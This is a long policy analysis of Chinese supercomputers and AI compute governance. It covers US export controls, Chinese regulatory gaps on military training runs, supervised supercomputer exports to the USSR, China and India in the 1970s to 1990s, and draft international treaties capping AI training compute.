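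An Nvidia spokesman dismissed the idea that the Chinese military relies on a small number of the company's chips, saying that China had enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare" (The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says*). Nvidia has an interest in this argument because it wants to sell in China. The army could well have plenty of domestic chips and still want Nvidia's for particular jobs, because most AI software runs on Nvidia hardware without changes, whereas the MT-3000 needs specially written code. The tenders are fairly strong evidence that military researchers still prefer Nvidia chips for some work, but weak evidence that they have enough of them to train a large model.

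### Sugon's 100,000-card system

Sugon, which had been on the US Entity List since 2019, announced in July 2026 that its Sugon 8000 cluster of 100,000 accelerator cards had gone into use. Mao and Liang (2026) say in *我国全国产十万卡AI超集群落成*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, that the cluster's chips, computing system, storage and network are all of Chinese design, and that it handles number formats from FP64 to 8-bit integers. *曙光8000正式落成，国产AI基础设施正式迈入十万卡时代* (2026), a promotional article, names Hygon, also listed in 2019, among the chip suppliers.

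The system may be smaller than advertised. According to the promotional article, over 70 applications had run on ten thousand cards, a tenth of the advertised number. By October, Wang and Ma were reporting more than 20 applications on the full system, but they described it as "capable of supporting" over 100,000 cards, which does not necessarily mean that it contains that many.

Neither report gives a peak speed. The accelerators in CNIS, the Chinese machine missing from the TOP500, each have an FP16 peak of about 470 trillion FLOP/s. If Sugon's cards were as fast, 100,000 of them would equal about 47,000 H100s and could do 10²⁵ FLOP in about a week at 40% of peak. Even with cards half as fast, Sugon's machine would be several times as powerful as OceanLight for AI.

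Alwihda Info's *China Activates Its First Fully Domestic 100,000-Card AI Supercluster* (2026), a reprint of a People's Daily article, places the system in Zhengzhou. The national centre there is on the Entity List, but the cluster may be at another site in the city. Sugon plans to sell time on the cluster to institutions, companies and individuals through a national computing network, and has started work on a second system of the same size with a research institute in Beijing. Any military unit that can open an account, directly or through a university, could presumably use the Zhengzhou cluster.

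"All-domestic" describes the design better than the supply chain. The reports do not identify the factory that made the cards or the origin of its equipment. If the factory depends on foreign machinery, American controls on chipmaking equipment could still limit how many such clusters Sugon can build, even though the clusters contain no American chips.

### Did the controls work?

Supporters of the controls can point to Tianhe-2A's delay, Phytium's loss of TSMC as its manufacturer, and the gap in AI performance between Nvidia's accelerators and the chips the listed centres now use. Even LineShine's LX2, which is faster for AI than the MT-3000 and the Sunway chip, uses roughly four times as much electricity per FP16 operation as an H100. An army that could buy H100s freely would have no reason to train a language model on any of these chips.

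Some of that gap would exist even without the controls. NUDT and NRCPC built their processors for scientific simulation, and an American designer with the same aim would also have given FP64 a large share of the chip. The controls explain the old manufacturing processes and slow memory better than they explain the low ratio of FP16 to FP64.

Critics argue that the controls created the industry they were meant to hold back. The Register predicted in 2015 that the Intel ban would encourage China to spend more on its own processors. The Next Platform made a similar argument in 2021 in *Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?*. An unnamed source told the publication that OceanLight and the Tianhe exascale machine had both reached their benchmark results in March 2021, over a year before the first American exascale computer entered the TOP500. If so, NUDT reached exascale with its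 own processor six years after its listing. This isn't evidence about the effects of the 2021 and 2022 rules, which came later.

American controls seem to explain only part of China's switch to domestic processors. China already wanted independence from foreign processors, and NRCPC must have begun designing TaihuLight's chip well before the first listings, because the machine led the TOP500 only 16 months after them. The ban probably gave NUDT more money and urgency, and it kept NUDT from buying Intel chips while the domestic ones matured.

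The critics' argument about tracking is stronger. Intel knew how many accelerators it had sold for Tianhe-2, and the American government could ask. When NUDT replaced them with the Matrix-2000, it told Dongarra that a Chinese factory had made the new accelerator but did not want the manufacturing process disclosed. The designers of the LX2 have been equally secretive. Proposals to track AI chips from the factory to the data centre would now cover these machines only if Chinese factories cooperated.

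Both positions could be true, since the controls could have kept the centres on worse hardware for years and also made that hardware harder to count. Most of the evidence needed to judge how much each effect matters is not public. Budgets for Chinese processor projects before and after February 2015 would show how far the ban changed their scale. Factory records would show what share of the chips work and what each working chip costs. The Next Platform points out that NUDT could tolerate a very low success rate if it didn't care about cost, so a finished supercomputer does not prove that China can make its chips efficiently. Tender records are the most accessible source. If military buyers stopped asking for Nvidia chips and paid ordinary prices for Huawei's, that would suggest that domestic supply had caught up. If they kept paying dealers a large premium for old A100s, the controls would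 still be having an effect.

The centres' job records would be the most important evidence, because they could show whether a lack of computing time had delayed any military project. Neither the export controls nor the earlier sales gave the United States access to these records. Even when Tianhe-2 ran entirely on Intel processors and accelerators, the American government could say only that it was "believed" to be used for nuclear work. The loss of tracking since then has therefore reduced what is known about how much hardware China has and where it is, but not what is known about its use.

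The 2015 rule allowed officials to approve a sale to NUDT or the three centres with conditions attached. In principle, these could have included inspections or access to records, as American licences for some supercomputer exports did in the 1980s and 1990s. But the presumption of denial makes such a licence very unlikely, and a centre that can obtain Chinese processors has little reason to accept those conditions.

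## Chinese civilian rules on AI and computing centres, and where they stop

The Chinese government could get the job records that American officials cannot. Its ministries could order every national supercomputing centre to report large AI training runs, but no national rule in force appears to require this. China's AI rules mostly govern services offered to the public, and its programmes for counting computing power are meant to put idle machines to use.

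### The 2023 measures and algorithm filing

The main rules are the interim measures on generative AI services, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with six other civilian agencies. Article 2 applies the measures to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or similar content to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

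A comparison by the law firm Han Kun (2023) shows that the final text dropped an earlier draft's explicit mention of developing generative AI products. Like the final text, the draft covered only products that served the public, so the change was smaller than it looks.

Article 17 also requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Han Kun's lawyers describe these as the core requirements for such products. They also report that a leading app store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps in July 2023, citing licensing requirements. App stores are a convenient place to enforce rules on public services, but this enforcement doesn't reach an army's internal models because they aren't distributed through app stores.

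Article 2 does not mention the armed forces. A military institute that trains a model for its own use is outside the measures, as a university would be, because it is not offering a service to the public. If the institute launched a public chatbot, the wording would cover it, though the Cyberspace Administration seems very unlikely to take action against a PLA unit.

### The newer provisions

A national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It has chapters on training data, model security and safety measures, but none on computing power. The "T" in its number means it is recommended, not compulsory. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says it is unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter parts in such a competitive industry.

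China also amended its Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026, adding a new article on AI, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). In CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), Article 20 commits the state to building computing infrastructure and to strengthening risk monitoring and "security supervision". The article sets no threshold and requires no one to report.

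In May 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, put a comprehensive AI law on its legislative agenda, along with rules on data, computing power and algorithms, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). China still had no such law in November, when a planning official again promised to speed it up, Caixin (2026) reported. The official spoke of legislation to "safeguard" data, computing power and algorithms as shared inputs. This wording suggests the aim is more to secure the supply of computing power than to limit it, but the drafters could add a reporting duty.

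Chinese officials do use size thresholds for other purposes. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026) orders energy inspections of computing facilities with more than 800 standard racks of 2.5 kilowatts each, or about 2 megawatts in total. LineShine draws 42 megawatts, so it would be far above the threshold if it were in Shanghai.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2025), a state research institute, comes closer to a threshold for AI. It advises that training a foundation model with over 100 billion parameters takes a cluster of about ten thousand cards and at least 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. For models of around ten billion parameters or fewer, it considers a centre with about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s enough. Six of NUDT's MT-3000 cabinets would reach that lower figure at peak FP16 performance. These figures are planning advice,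 though a regulator could turn them into reporting thresholds.

### What the laws leave to the Central Military Commission

The Central Military Commission commands China's armed forces under Article 15 of the National Defence Law (China Justice Observer's *Law of China on National Defense*). Several civilian laws leave military matters to the commission.

Under Article 54 of the Data Security Law, the Commission writes the measures for protecting military data. In DigiChina's English translation, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), it does so "according to provisions separate from this Law". But the Chinese wording, 依据本法另行制定, means that the Commission makes the measures separately and on the basis of this law. The law's general principles should therefore cover military data, while the Commission decides how to apply them.

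The Cybersecurity Law has a similar clause in Article 79, under which the Commission "shall separately regulate the security protection of military networks" (CSET's translation). The law defines a network broadly enough to include a supercomputer, but it doesn't define a military network.

Both clauses are about protecting data and networks, and neither would clearly exempt the army from a future law on reporting computing power. The more general obstacle is in the Legislation Law, which governs how Chinese laws and regulations are made. Article 117 empowers the Commission to make military regulations under the constitution and the laws, and provides that these "are implemented within the armed forces" (军事法规、军事规章在武装力量内部实施).

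That last phrase also limits the Commission. It could order a PLA institute to report its training runs, but a military regulation could not by itself make a civilian computing centre report them. A civilian ministry can regulate the centre but has no command over the institute.

A law passed by the national legislature could bind both civilian and military bodies, since the Central Military Commission must follow the law. The State Council and the Commission could also issue a joint rule. They already share responsibility for conscription and the militia under the defence law, as published by China Justice Observer. If the State Council acted alone, the Commission could ask the legislature to review a regulation that it thought conflicted with the constitution or a law.

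### The national count of computing power

China has been building a "national integrated computing network" to connect data centres and supercomputing centres. The purpose is economic, since demand is concentrated in the east and cheap capacity in the west, and many centres have idle machines. Two parts of the government are counting existing computing resources.

The industry ministry monitors computing resources through the China Computing Platform. In January 2026 the ministry ordered automated monitoring in all 31 mainland provinces and at key computing companies by the end of the year, according to the state broadcaster CCTV (2026). In September the platform announced that nationwide monitoring was in place. The trade newspaper People's Posts and Telecommunications News (2026) lists support for "industry regulation" among the monitoring's uses, so the data is already meant partly for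 regulators.

The National Data Administration has a separate platform for monitoring and scheduling computing power. By late August it covered AI computing totalling 1.45 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at FP16, according to Yicai's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026). That is about two-thirds of the national total in June, which was 2.185 × 10²¹ FLOP/s (Economic Information Daily, 2026). People's Daily (2026) gives the share as over 60%. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, put it at roughly 70% in China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) and described a database that updates in real time.

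The remaining third equals about 740,000 H100s, or about 70 times the largest estimate for Tianhe Xingyi. Tianhe Xingyi, OceanLight and LineShine together would make up about 1.3% of the national total, so leaving out all three would not noticeably change the coverage figures. They may not be in the total, because it covers "intelligent computing", which Chinese statistics usually separate from supercomputing.

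Some of the local systems behind the count rely on operators volunteering. In Shanghai, suppliers apply to join the city's platform and must then report the type and scale of their computing power (Shanghai Data Bureau, 2026). The industry ministry's plan for connecting the country's computing resources, *算力互联互通行动计划*, aims to give "public" computing power standard identifiers and link nearly all of it by 2028. A cluster that the army keeps for itself is presumably not public in this sense.

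The monitoring data would be a good start for a regulator building a register of large civilian machines, including each machine's capacity and perhaps how busy it is. The data would be less useful for finding military machines because, as with the TOP500, a machine's absence proves little.

### The National Supercomputing Internet

The National Supercomputing Internet operates closer to the level of individual jobs. It is an online marketplace backed by the science ministry, where users buy software and computing time at many centres. By the end of 2025 it had more than a million users and had run 196 million jobs, with a peak of 1.03 million in one day, according to Science and Technology Daily (2026).

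Huanqiu reports that more than 30 large centres have joined the marketplace. They include the national centre in Taiyuan, whose deputy director said that membership let it sell idle time. An AI innovation centre in Changsha is also a member, but it is separate from the national centre with the older Tianhe machine. It is unconfirmed whether the centres in Tianjin, Guangzhou or Wuxi offer their military-built computers through the marketplace.

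Sugon is the clearest defence-linked participant. People's Daily reports that the Sugon 8000 is at the marketplace's core node in Zhengzhou and is connected to the national scheduling system.

Cao Zhennan, a supercomputing official, told Science and Technology Daily early in 2026 that the node's capacity equalled a fifth to a quarter of China's 2025 total. The node then had just over 30,000 AI cards. If they were as fast as the accelerators in CNIS, they would have supplied about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, less than 2% of the national AI total for mid-2025, so Cao may have meant supercomputing capacity alone.

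To bill its customers, the marketplace presumably records the account, the centre and the hours used. That could be enough to spot a training run, since few other jobs occupy thousands of accelerators for weeks. But there are ways around it:

- **Buying directly.** The wind-field project bought its node-hours from the Tianjin centre by contract, and such a sale need not appear in a marketplace's records.
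- **Splitting the run.** Huanqiu quotes Cao as saying that the average user is on about three centres at once. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology describes a test in which China Unicom trained a model across sites 300 kilometres apart and kept over 95% of the efficiency of a single cluster. Each site would see only part of such a run.

### Two customers at the Tianjin centre

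Suppose a civilian university and a military institute each rent 256 MT-3000 nodes on the same machine, at the same civilian centre in Tianjin, for two months. Each rental is about 360,000 node-hours, the size of the wind-field order. At the speed the Beihang team measured, each customer could do about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, enough to train a 7-billion-parameter model on some 550 billion tokens.

| Step | University | Military institute |
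|---|---|---|
| Renting the nodes | Silent on declaring the purpose | Silent |
| Training the model | No threshold and no report | No threshold and no report |
| Using sensitive data | Risk report to a civilian department if the data is "important" | Commission's measures for military data; secrecy law for state secrets |
| Keeping network logs | Centre keeps them for at least six months | Same, unless this counts as a military network (silent) |
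| Using the model internally | No filing | No civilian filing; military orders may apply |
| Offering it to the public | Assessment and filing if it can shape opinion or mobilise people | Same wording, doubtful enforcement |

At the first step, the centre will normally know who its customer is, because it has to bill somebody. The Cybersecurity Law also requires operators to check users' real identities, but only for services such as internet access, telephone lines and messaging. It is unclear whether renting a supercomputer counts as such a service. Even if it does, the identity check would not show what the job is for.

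The logs might reveal more. Article 23, as CSET translates it, requires network operators to record the network's operation and any security incidents, but the law doesn't specify whether this includes the scheduler's record of which job used which nodes. The centre doesn't have to send the logs to anyone routinely, and it could delete them after six months unless another rule or a contract required it to keep them longer.

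Police and state security agencies can demand technical help from the centre when protecting national security or investigating crimes. This lets them obtain the records of both jobs if they already have a reason to look. Under Article 32, departments that obtain information while protecting cybersecurity may use it only for that purpose, which makes it less useful for AI regulation.

Data is the only part of the training itself that could trigger a compulsory report. Under Article 30 of the Data Security Law, anyone handling "important data" must periodically send the responsible department a risk assessment. In DigiChina's translation, the assessment covers the type and amount of data and the circumstances in which the organisation handles it. A university might therefore have to disclose a project that trained on detailed geological surveys, but would not have to disclose one that did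 the same amount of computing on ordinary web text. The law doesn't settle whether the university, the computing centre or both should file when the university rents the centre's machine.

The military institute may well have to report much more to its superiors than the university reports to anyone. The Commission could require approval for every rented node-hour, and outsiders might not know. But a civilian regulator in Tianjin would have no automatic right to see those reports or approvals.

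The simplest way to close the gap would be for the coming AI legislation to require anyone who sells computing time to report jobs above a certain size, whoever the customer is. This rule would cover both runs in this example, because the seller is civilian in both. The centre could still report the node-hours and a customer code if secrecy law prevented it from naming the institute or its project. The rule would not apply to a computer that the army runs on its own base, where there is no civilian seller, unless the legislature or the Commission extended it.

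Foreign governments would not automatically see these reports either. The Data Security Law forbids Chinese organisations from giving stored data to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. A treaty inspectorate is neither a court nor a law enforcement agency, but a centre with military customers would still be unlikely to hand over its job records without asking Beijing first.

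## Supercomputers sold abroad under supervision in the 1980s and 1990s

From the 1970s to the 1990s, American companies could often export large computers to countries such as the Soviet Union, China and India only if the buyer accepted limits on who used the machine and for what. Some governments gave foreigners records of the jobs run on these computers because they could not buy a powerful machine any other way. A Chinese centre would now be reluctant to hand over such records. These sales are the closest precedent for one state checking what another state computes.

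Japan, the other main maker of supercomputers, agreed with the United States in the 1980s to put safeguards on its exports. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in its 1998 summary *Export Controls* that Japan, Germany and Britain all had controls similar to the American ones. The American safeguard plans are the best documented.

### Supervision by the supplier

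An early model comes from 1975, when IBM wanted to sell a reservation system with two mainframe computers to Intourist, the Soviet travel agency. Ellsworth (1975), in *Letter to Honorable Rogers C. B. Morton from Robert Ellsworth*, sent the Commerce Secretary a government task force's report on how to keep the Soviet armed forces from using the machines. The task force took no position on the sale but proposed conditions for it:

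- IBM's Western staff would work at the site for at least three years and have access to the computers at all times.
- Intourist would run only IBM's operating system, which kept accounts of the machine's use.
- The US embassy would receive a monthly report, countersigned by IBM, that divided each processor's hours between maintenance, software development, Intourist's own work and idle time.
- After the first year, IBM would keep no more than four months' supply of spare parts on site.

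The last condition made the others enforceable. If Intourist broke the terms, the US government could order IBM to withdraw its staff and stop all support, and the computers would eventually break down.

The accounting was fairly loose, since Intourist would have to provide further information only if more than a quarter of the running time was inadequately explained. At the speed measured in the BaGuaLu experiment, the same tolerance would let OceanLight's operator leave about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year unexplained, four-fifths of the estimated training compute of DeepSeek's V4.

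The task force also asked whether IBM could make the processors unsuitable for weapons work. Disabling their floating-point arithmetic would have cost about $50,000, but Soviet engineers could have restored it with a small change to the wiring and a disc that came with every machine of that type. Slowing the arithmetic down would have cost about $3 million. The task force concluded that no practical change to the processors would work.

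It also found no safeguard against use by the KGB, the Soviet security service. A weapons calculation might show up in the accounts because it would be a different program from a hotel booking. But the KGB would want the same travel records as Intourist, so its use would look like ordinary business. Job logs have the same weakness with AI, because they can record that a university trained a language model but not that an army later used the model.

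China accepted a lighter version of this supervision for an oil-exploration computer. *Computers for China* (Gong, 2025) describes how the French subsidiary of Control Data, an American company, agreed in 1974 to sell China a Cyber 172 to process seismic data from offshore surveys. American officials first asked for restrictions lasting at least three years. Control Data instead offered to keep a technician on site for eighteen months, with possible later visits. The Chinese import corporation agreed in principle but would not give the technician unrestricted access. The United States approved the sale in October 1976, and the computer arrived in September 1979.

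The narrow purpose helped. In 1975 American officials had refused a licence for another computer, the Burroughs B-7700, which had many possible uses and would have needed strict on-site safeguards that China would not accept. China also had few alternatives. The CIA judged that year that Chinese computers were only as effective as American ones from a decade earlier.

### Two Cray computers for India

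India's weather service bought the best-known supervised supercomputer. India had asked for a two-processor Cray XMP-24, which American officials considered too advanced, and settled for the $20 million single-processor XMP-14, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. The two governments signed the agreement in October 1987, and the weather centre, NCMRWF, says the machine was inaugurated in March 1989. It remained under direct American security until 1994, according to Martin and Raghuram's *Fray over Cray*.

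Some evidence suggests that the supervision worked. *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021) reprints a 1993 newspaper article by Stuart Auerbach that describes Indian press reports from 1992. According to those reports, aeronautical engineers asked to use the weather computer for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles, and were turned away. Cray's officials cited the reports because they wanted permission for another sale, but the reports came from Indian newspapers that were complaining about the restrictions. They show that the guards could stop people who asked openly, but not whether anyone ran weapons calculations disguised as a weather forecast.

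In the other sale, Cray built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but American agencies argued for two years about the safeguards, and India withdrew in December 1992. By then the Indian government had spent a similar sum developing its own supercomputer, the Param, which linked up to 256 small, readily available processors. India could use the latest Param for nuclear work without anyone's permission. Auerbach reported that it was 28 times as powerful as the undelivered Cray, although still far behind Cray's best machines.

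Gary Milhollin, who ran an American arms-control project, said that India's need to build its own computer vindicated the policy. He had a point, since the Param took three years to design and a parallel machine was harder to program. The refusal may have slowed India's weapons work for a few years, but it left the United States with no way to supervise the Param as it had supervised the weather computer.

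### The standard security plan

By the 1990s, American regulations listed up to 36 safeguards that officials could attach to a licence, including daily inspection of usage logs and quarterly audits by an independent consultant. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* describes a later version of the standard safeguards, from after 2006. The buyer had to sign a plan that allowed only approved activities and prohibited work on nuclear weapons and missiles. The buyer also needed American permission to move or upgrade the computer or let anyone use it remotely.

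The plan also required security staff to approve each user, inspect programs when necessary and remove any that broke the licence conditions. The buyer had to keep at least two years of usage records and admit American inspectors at short notice. The inspectors could analyse any program on the machine and compare the logs with the approved uses.

An operator who followed this plan honestly could hardly hide a large AI training run. But the plan doesn't require the security staff to work for the supplier or the US government. If they worked for the buyer, they would have to enforce a foreign government's rules against their own colleagues.

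These plans were meant to keep military work off civilian computers. The standard plan allowed national security work only if the exporting country's government authorised it. The plans would have been little use for supervising an army's own computer.

### MTOPS and the country tiers

In January 1996 the United States stopped requiring licences for most of these exports. It rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, a measure of peak speed that gave less weight to arithmetic on shorter numbers. The rules placed every country in one of four tiers.

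| Tier | Examples | Licence required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan | No |
| 2 | South Korea, South Africa, Latin America | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, India, Russia, Pakistan | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons-related buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, North Korea | Almost total embargo |

A computer rated at 2,000 MTOPS did about 2 billion operations a second. A single Nvidia H100 is roughly 17,000 times as fast in FP64.

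The weak point in tier 3 was the range between its two limits, 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS. Exporters could ship a computer in that range without a licence if they judged the buyer to be civilian, so a Chinese military buyer only had to appear civilian to the exporter.

### The Sun server in Changsha

The sale of a server made by Sun Microsystems, an American company, exposed this weakness within a year. In December 1996 a Hong Kong reseller, Automated Systems, sold the server to what it described as a scientific institute in China. Sun exported it to the "Changsha Institute of Science and Technology" in February 1997. The server was rated at about 2,700 MTOPS, a level that required a licence if the buyer was military but not if it was civilian.

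According to the Bureau of Export Administration (2002), then the name of the Commerce Department's export agency, investigators were falsely told in March 1997 that the computer was for "city electricity". The reseller later told Sun that the institute was an educational body under the Ministry of Education. China's trade ministry first denied the institute had military links. It then said the institute did not exist and the real buyer was Yuanwang, a company reportedly tied to the state commission for the defence industry. The ministry refused to help recover the computer, but Sun got it back in November 1997.

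The institute was NUDT. The 2003 settlement with Sun's Hong Kong subsidiaries gives it an address in Changsha and describes it as "also known as the National University of Defense Technology". The subsidiaries neither admitted nor denied the allegations, but the identification is convincing. NUDT had been called the Changsha Institute of Technology for most of the 1970s, and BIS's *Sun Microsystems, Inc. Settles Charges over Unlicensed Exports* (2003) describes the institute as a military buyer that taught missile and rocket technology. Yuanwang may have been NUDT's purchasing agent, which would explain why the ministry named a different buyer.

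The two subsidiaries paid $11,000 each, the maximum for one violation. Automated Systems paid $22,000 and the parent company $269,000, in a settlement that also covered a sale to the Egyptian army and breaches of other licences.

The server probably mattered little to NUDT's computing. In the same year, the university unveiled its Yinhe-3 supercomputer, which was rated at about 10,000 MTOPS, almost four times as fast as the server. The controls on complete computers had not stopped NUDT from building the Yinhe-3 with imported Western microprocessors.

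### Visits after shipment

The Changsha sale and sales to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories led Congress to tighten the rules in a law that took effect in November 1997. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in a tier 3 country. If any reviewing agency objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. The department also had to visit every exported computer above that limit.

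The advance notices had some effect. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) counted 503 notices for China between February 1998 and March 1999. Agencies required licences for 59 of these sales. The Commerce Department approved nine, denied three and returned the other 47 applications, which in effect blocked those sales, although some exporters may have applied again.

The visits to China almost entirely failed. The table shows GAO's figures for the law's first year.

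| Country | Computers exported | Visits completed | Share visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| 15 others | 55 | 20 | 36% |

A higher count of exports to China, 603 machines since 1996, includes 434 that companies only said they intended to ship in the first nine months of 1998. Many of those sales evidently happened later or not at all.

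China had refused such visits since the early 1980s on grounds of sovereignty. In June 1998 it accepted an arrangement with the Commerce Department that was not legally binding. Its terms left China in control:

- China could refuse a request, or choose when the visit took place.
- A Chinese ministry would do the checking, and American officials could attend only if invited.
- No visit could take place more than six months after the computer arrived.

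Of the 190 computers that nobody visited, 105 had arrived before the arrangement began. Another 82 arrived later but lacked a Chinese end-user certificate, a government document that named the buyer and was required for a visit. The Commerce Department did not make exporters obtain these certificates until February 1999. Requests to visit the last three computers were still pending. The United States was therefore partly responsible for the missed visits, but Russia and India had let inspectors see most of their machines under the same law.

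### What a visit could establish

Inspectors had instructions to record the computer's serial number and location, look for upgrades, ask who had remote access, and note any signs of military ownership or weapons work. They also had to consider whether the security seemed too strict for a commercial site. But they had no special training in computers. GAO found that a completed visit usually confirmed that the computer was in the right building, but not how its owner used it.

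The Commerce Department reported favourable results from all 104 completed visits. An unfinished check found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military buyer. These may have been the two servers that Sun exported to the Egyptian army in December 1997. A change of owner is easier to detect than a change in the programs a computer runs.

Inspectors would have had to examine a machine's internal records to find out what it had run, which was expensive and intrusive. Specialists at the American weapons laboratories thought an owner could easily hide the true use anyway. The security plans gave inspectors the right to examine these records, but by 1998 the Commerce Department was not reviewing logs or monitoring any exported computer remotely. It left most of the checking to the sellers, who had little reason to accuse a customer.

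### Why the regime decayed

The limits rose quickly because ordinary computers kept passing them. Officials raised the threshold for a high-performance computer from 195 MTOPS in 1993 to 2,000 in 1996. In July 1999 the government announced new licensing limits of 6,500 MTOPS for military buyers in tier 3 countries and 12,300 for civilian buyers there. Companies were expected to sell single chips rated above 2,000 MTOPS by early 2000, according to a government review quoted in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document *Guidance for ECCN 3A981 with respect to controls on fingerprint analysis equipment*. By 2004 exporters had to file reports after licensed shipments to tier 3 countries only if the computers exceeded 190,000 MTOPS, according to BIS.

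The 1997 law still required a visit to every computer above 2,000 MTOPS, a category that would soon include office computers. The Commerce Department warned that the visits would become impossible, though GAO noted that the department had not determined when.

Buyers could also avoid the limits by linking small computers together. In April 1998 Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, built a cluster called Avalon in four days from 70 commercially available processors. It cost $150,000 and was rated at almost 38,000 MTOPS, more than five times the limit for civilian buyers in China. Industry and government experts had concluded at a meeting six months earlier that such clusters could not replace supercomputers for every problem, and that a foreign state could take years to write the software. An exporter could also sell a machine below the limit and leave the buyer to add processors later.

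The United States may not have had to relax the rules as early as it did. The government justified the 1996 limits partly with a Stanford study, which concluded that computers rated up to 7,000 MTOPS would be impossible to control by 1997. But GAO's *Export Controls* found in 1998 that tier 3 countries could not buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions, and that the machines Russia, China and India had built themselves were believed to be limited. American companies also wanted access to a fast-growing Chinese market. The United States kept approving sales while China refused visits, so China lost very little by refusing.

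Supervision depended on buyers having few alternative suppliers. In the 1980s, a customer whom Cray refused could turn only to a few other companies, mostly American or Japanese and subject to similar controls. Buyers also needed the seller's engineers and spare parts, which gave the seller some influence for years after delivery. Microprocessors removed much of that influence, because a buyer could order thousands of them through dealers and repair the machine without the manufacturer's help.

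Later listings and chip rules restored some American control over supply, but not the right to inspect. NUDT is part of the PLA, so if a Tianhe were built around NUDT's own processors, the supplier's resident engineer would be a PLA employee.

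## Draft treaties with compute caps, applied to these machines

A country that builds its own processors has no foreign seller to supervise it, but its government could still accept limits by treaty. Several research and campaign groups have drafted international agreements that cap the computing power used for AI, but none is in force. The main provision of an early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, co-written by the campaigner Andrea Miotti, was a worldwide ban on using more than a set amount of computing power. Later proposals added rules on chips, sites and inspections.

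One of the most detailed draft treaties comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. Its researchers believe that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, would probably kill everyone if anyone built it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full treaty text with commentary, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) summarizes the treaty's fifteen articles. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus, and a technical body would carry it out.

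Under the draft treaty, each government promises not to exceed the training cap itself and not to let anyone in its jurisdiction exceed it. That wording covers an army without mentioning one, because an army is part of the state. The EU's duty on model providers and China's rules on public services do not extend to armies in this way.

### The training caps in the MIRI draft

The draft has three thresholds, all measured in total FLOP:

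- **10²⁴:** no one may carry out a larger training run.
- **10²³:** no one may give a model that predates the agreement more further training than this.
- **10²²:** any larger run needs approval in advance, and the technical body may monitor it.

The highest threshold is about a tenth of the estimated training compute of DeepSeek's V4. Scher and colleagues set it slightly below the level of strong models in August 2025, which left some room for better algorithms.

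For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the operator must give the technical body all the training code, supervised access to all the data, and an estimate of the computing power. An American and a Chinese inspector on-site must then approve the run in writing. The inspectors may not take data away, but the technical body can ask for copies of the model, including the finished one. A PLA institute would therefore have to show its training data to an American official, and the Pentagon would have to show its own to a Chinese official.

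The draft's definition of a training run includes any process that adjusts an AI's parameters, so it applies to scientific models as well as chatbots. The chemistry model that ran on LineShine at 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would pass the monitoring threshold in a little over two hours and the threshold for the ban in about ten days. The technical body can grant exceptions for safe applications, and a chemistry team would probably get one. A weapons laboratory training a network to speed up its warhead simulations could also apply, but it would have to disclose the network's purpose.

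The caps leave an army plenty of room to adapt existing models. DeepSeek's V4 uses 49 billion parameters for each token, so an institute could train it on about 34 billion tokens of its own data before reaching the threshold for monitoring, and on about 340 billion before reaching the ban. That is probably more text than most military projects have. Running a finished model doesn't count towards any of the thresholds. The draft is meant to stop new and more capable models, and most military uses of today's models could continue under it.

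### Declared sites and challenge inspections

To make the caps enforceable, Scher and colleagues require every "covered chip cluster", meaning one with more than 16 H100-equivalents of speed or memory, to be at a site that its government has declared. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Using 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, they would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. An undeclared cluster below the limit could therefore break the ban only very slowly.

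Each government has 120 days to find its covered clusters, move them to declared sites and register them. The register lists locations, chip types, quantities, serial numbers and network links, and the government updates it every 90 days. Large data centres can stay where they are if they accept monitoring. An appendix gives a different timetable, in which the authorities find the largest clusters first and need until the second year to find them all:

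| Deadline | Size in H100-equivalents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Over 10,000 | LineShine; Tianhe Xingyi at its largest estimate |
| Day 10 | Over 1,000 | OceanLight |
| Day 100 | Over 100 | Ten of NUDT's MT-3000 cabinets |
| Year 2 | Over 16 | One such cabinet |

The examples use the machines' estimated FP16 peaks. The publicly known military-built machines would be the first on the register, while a few cabinets in a military laboratory could stay off it for two years.

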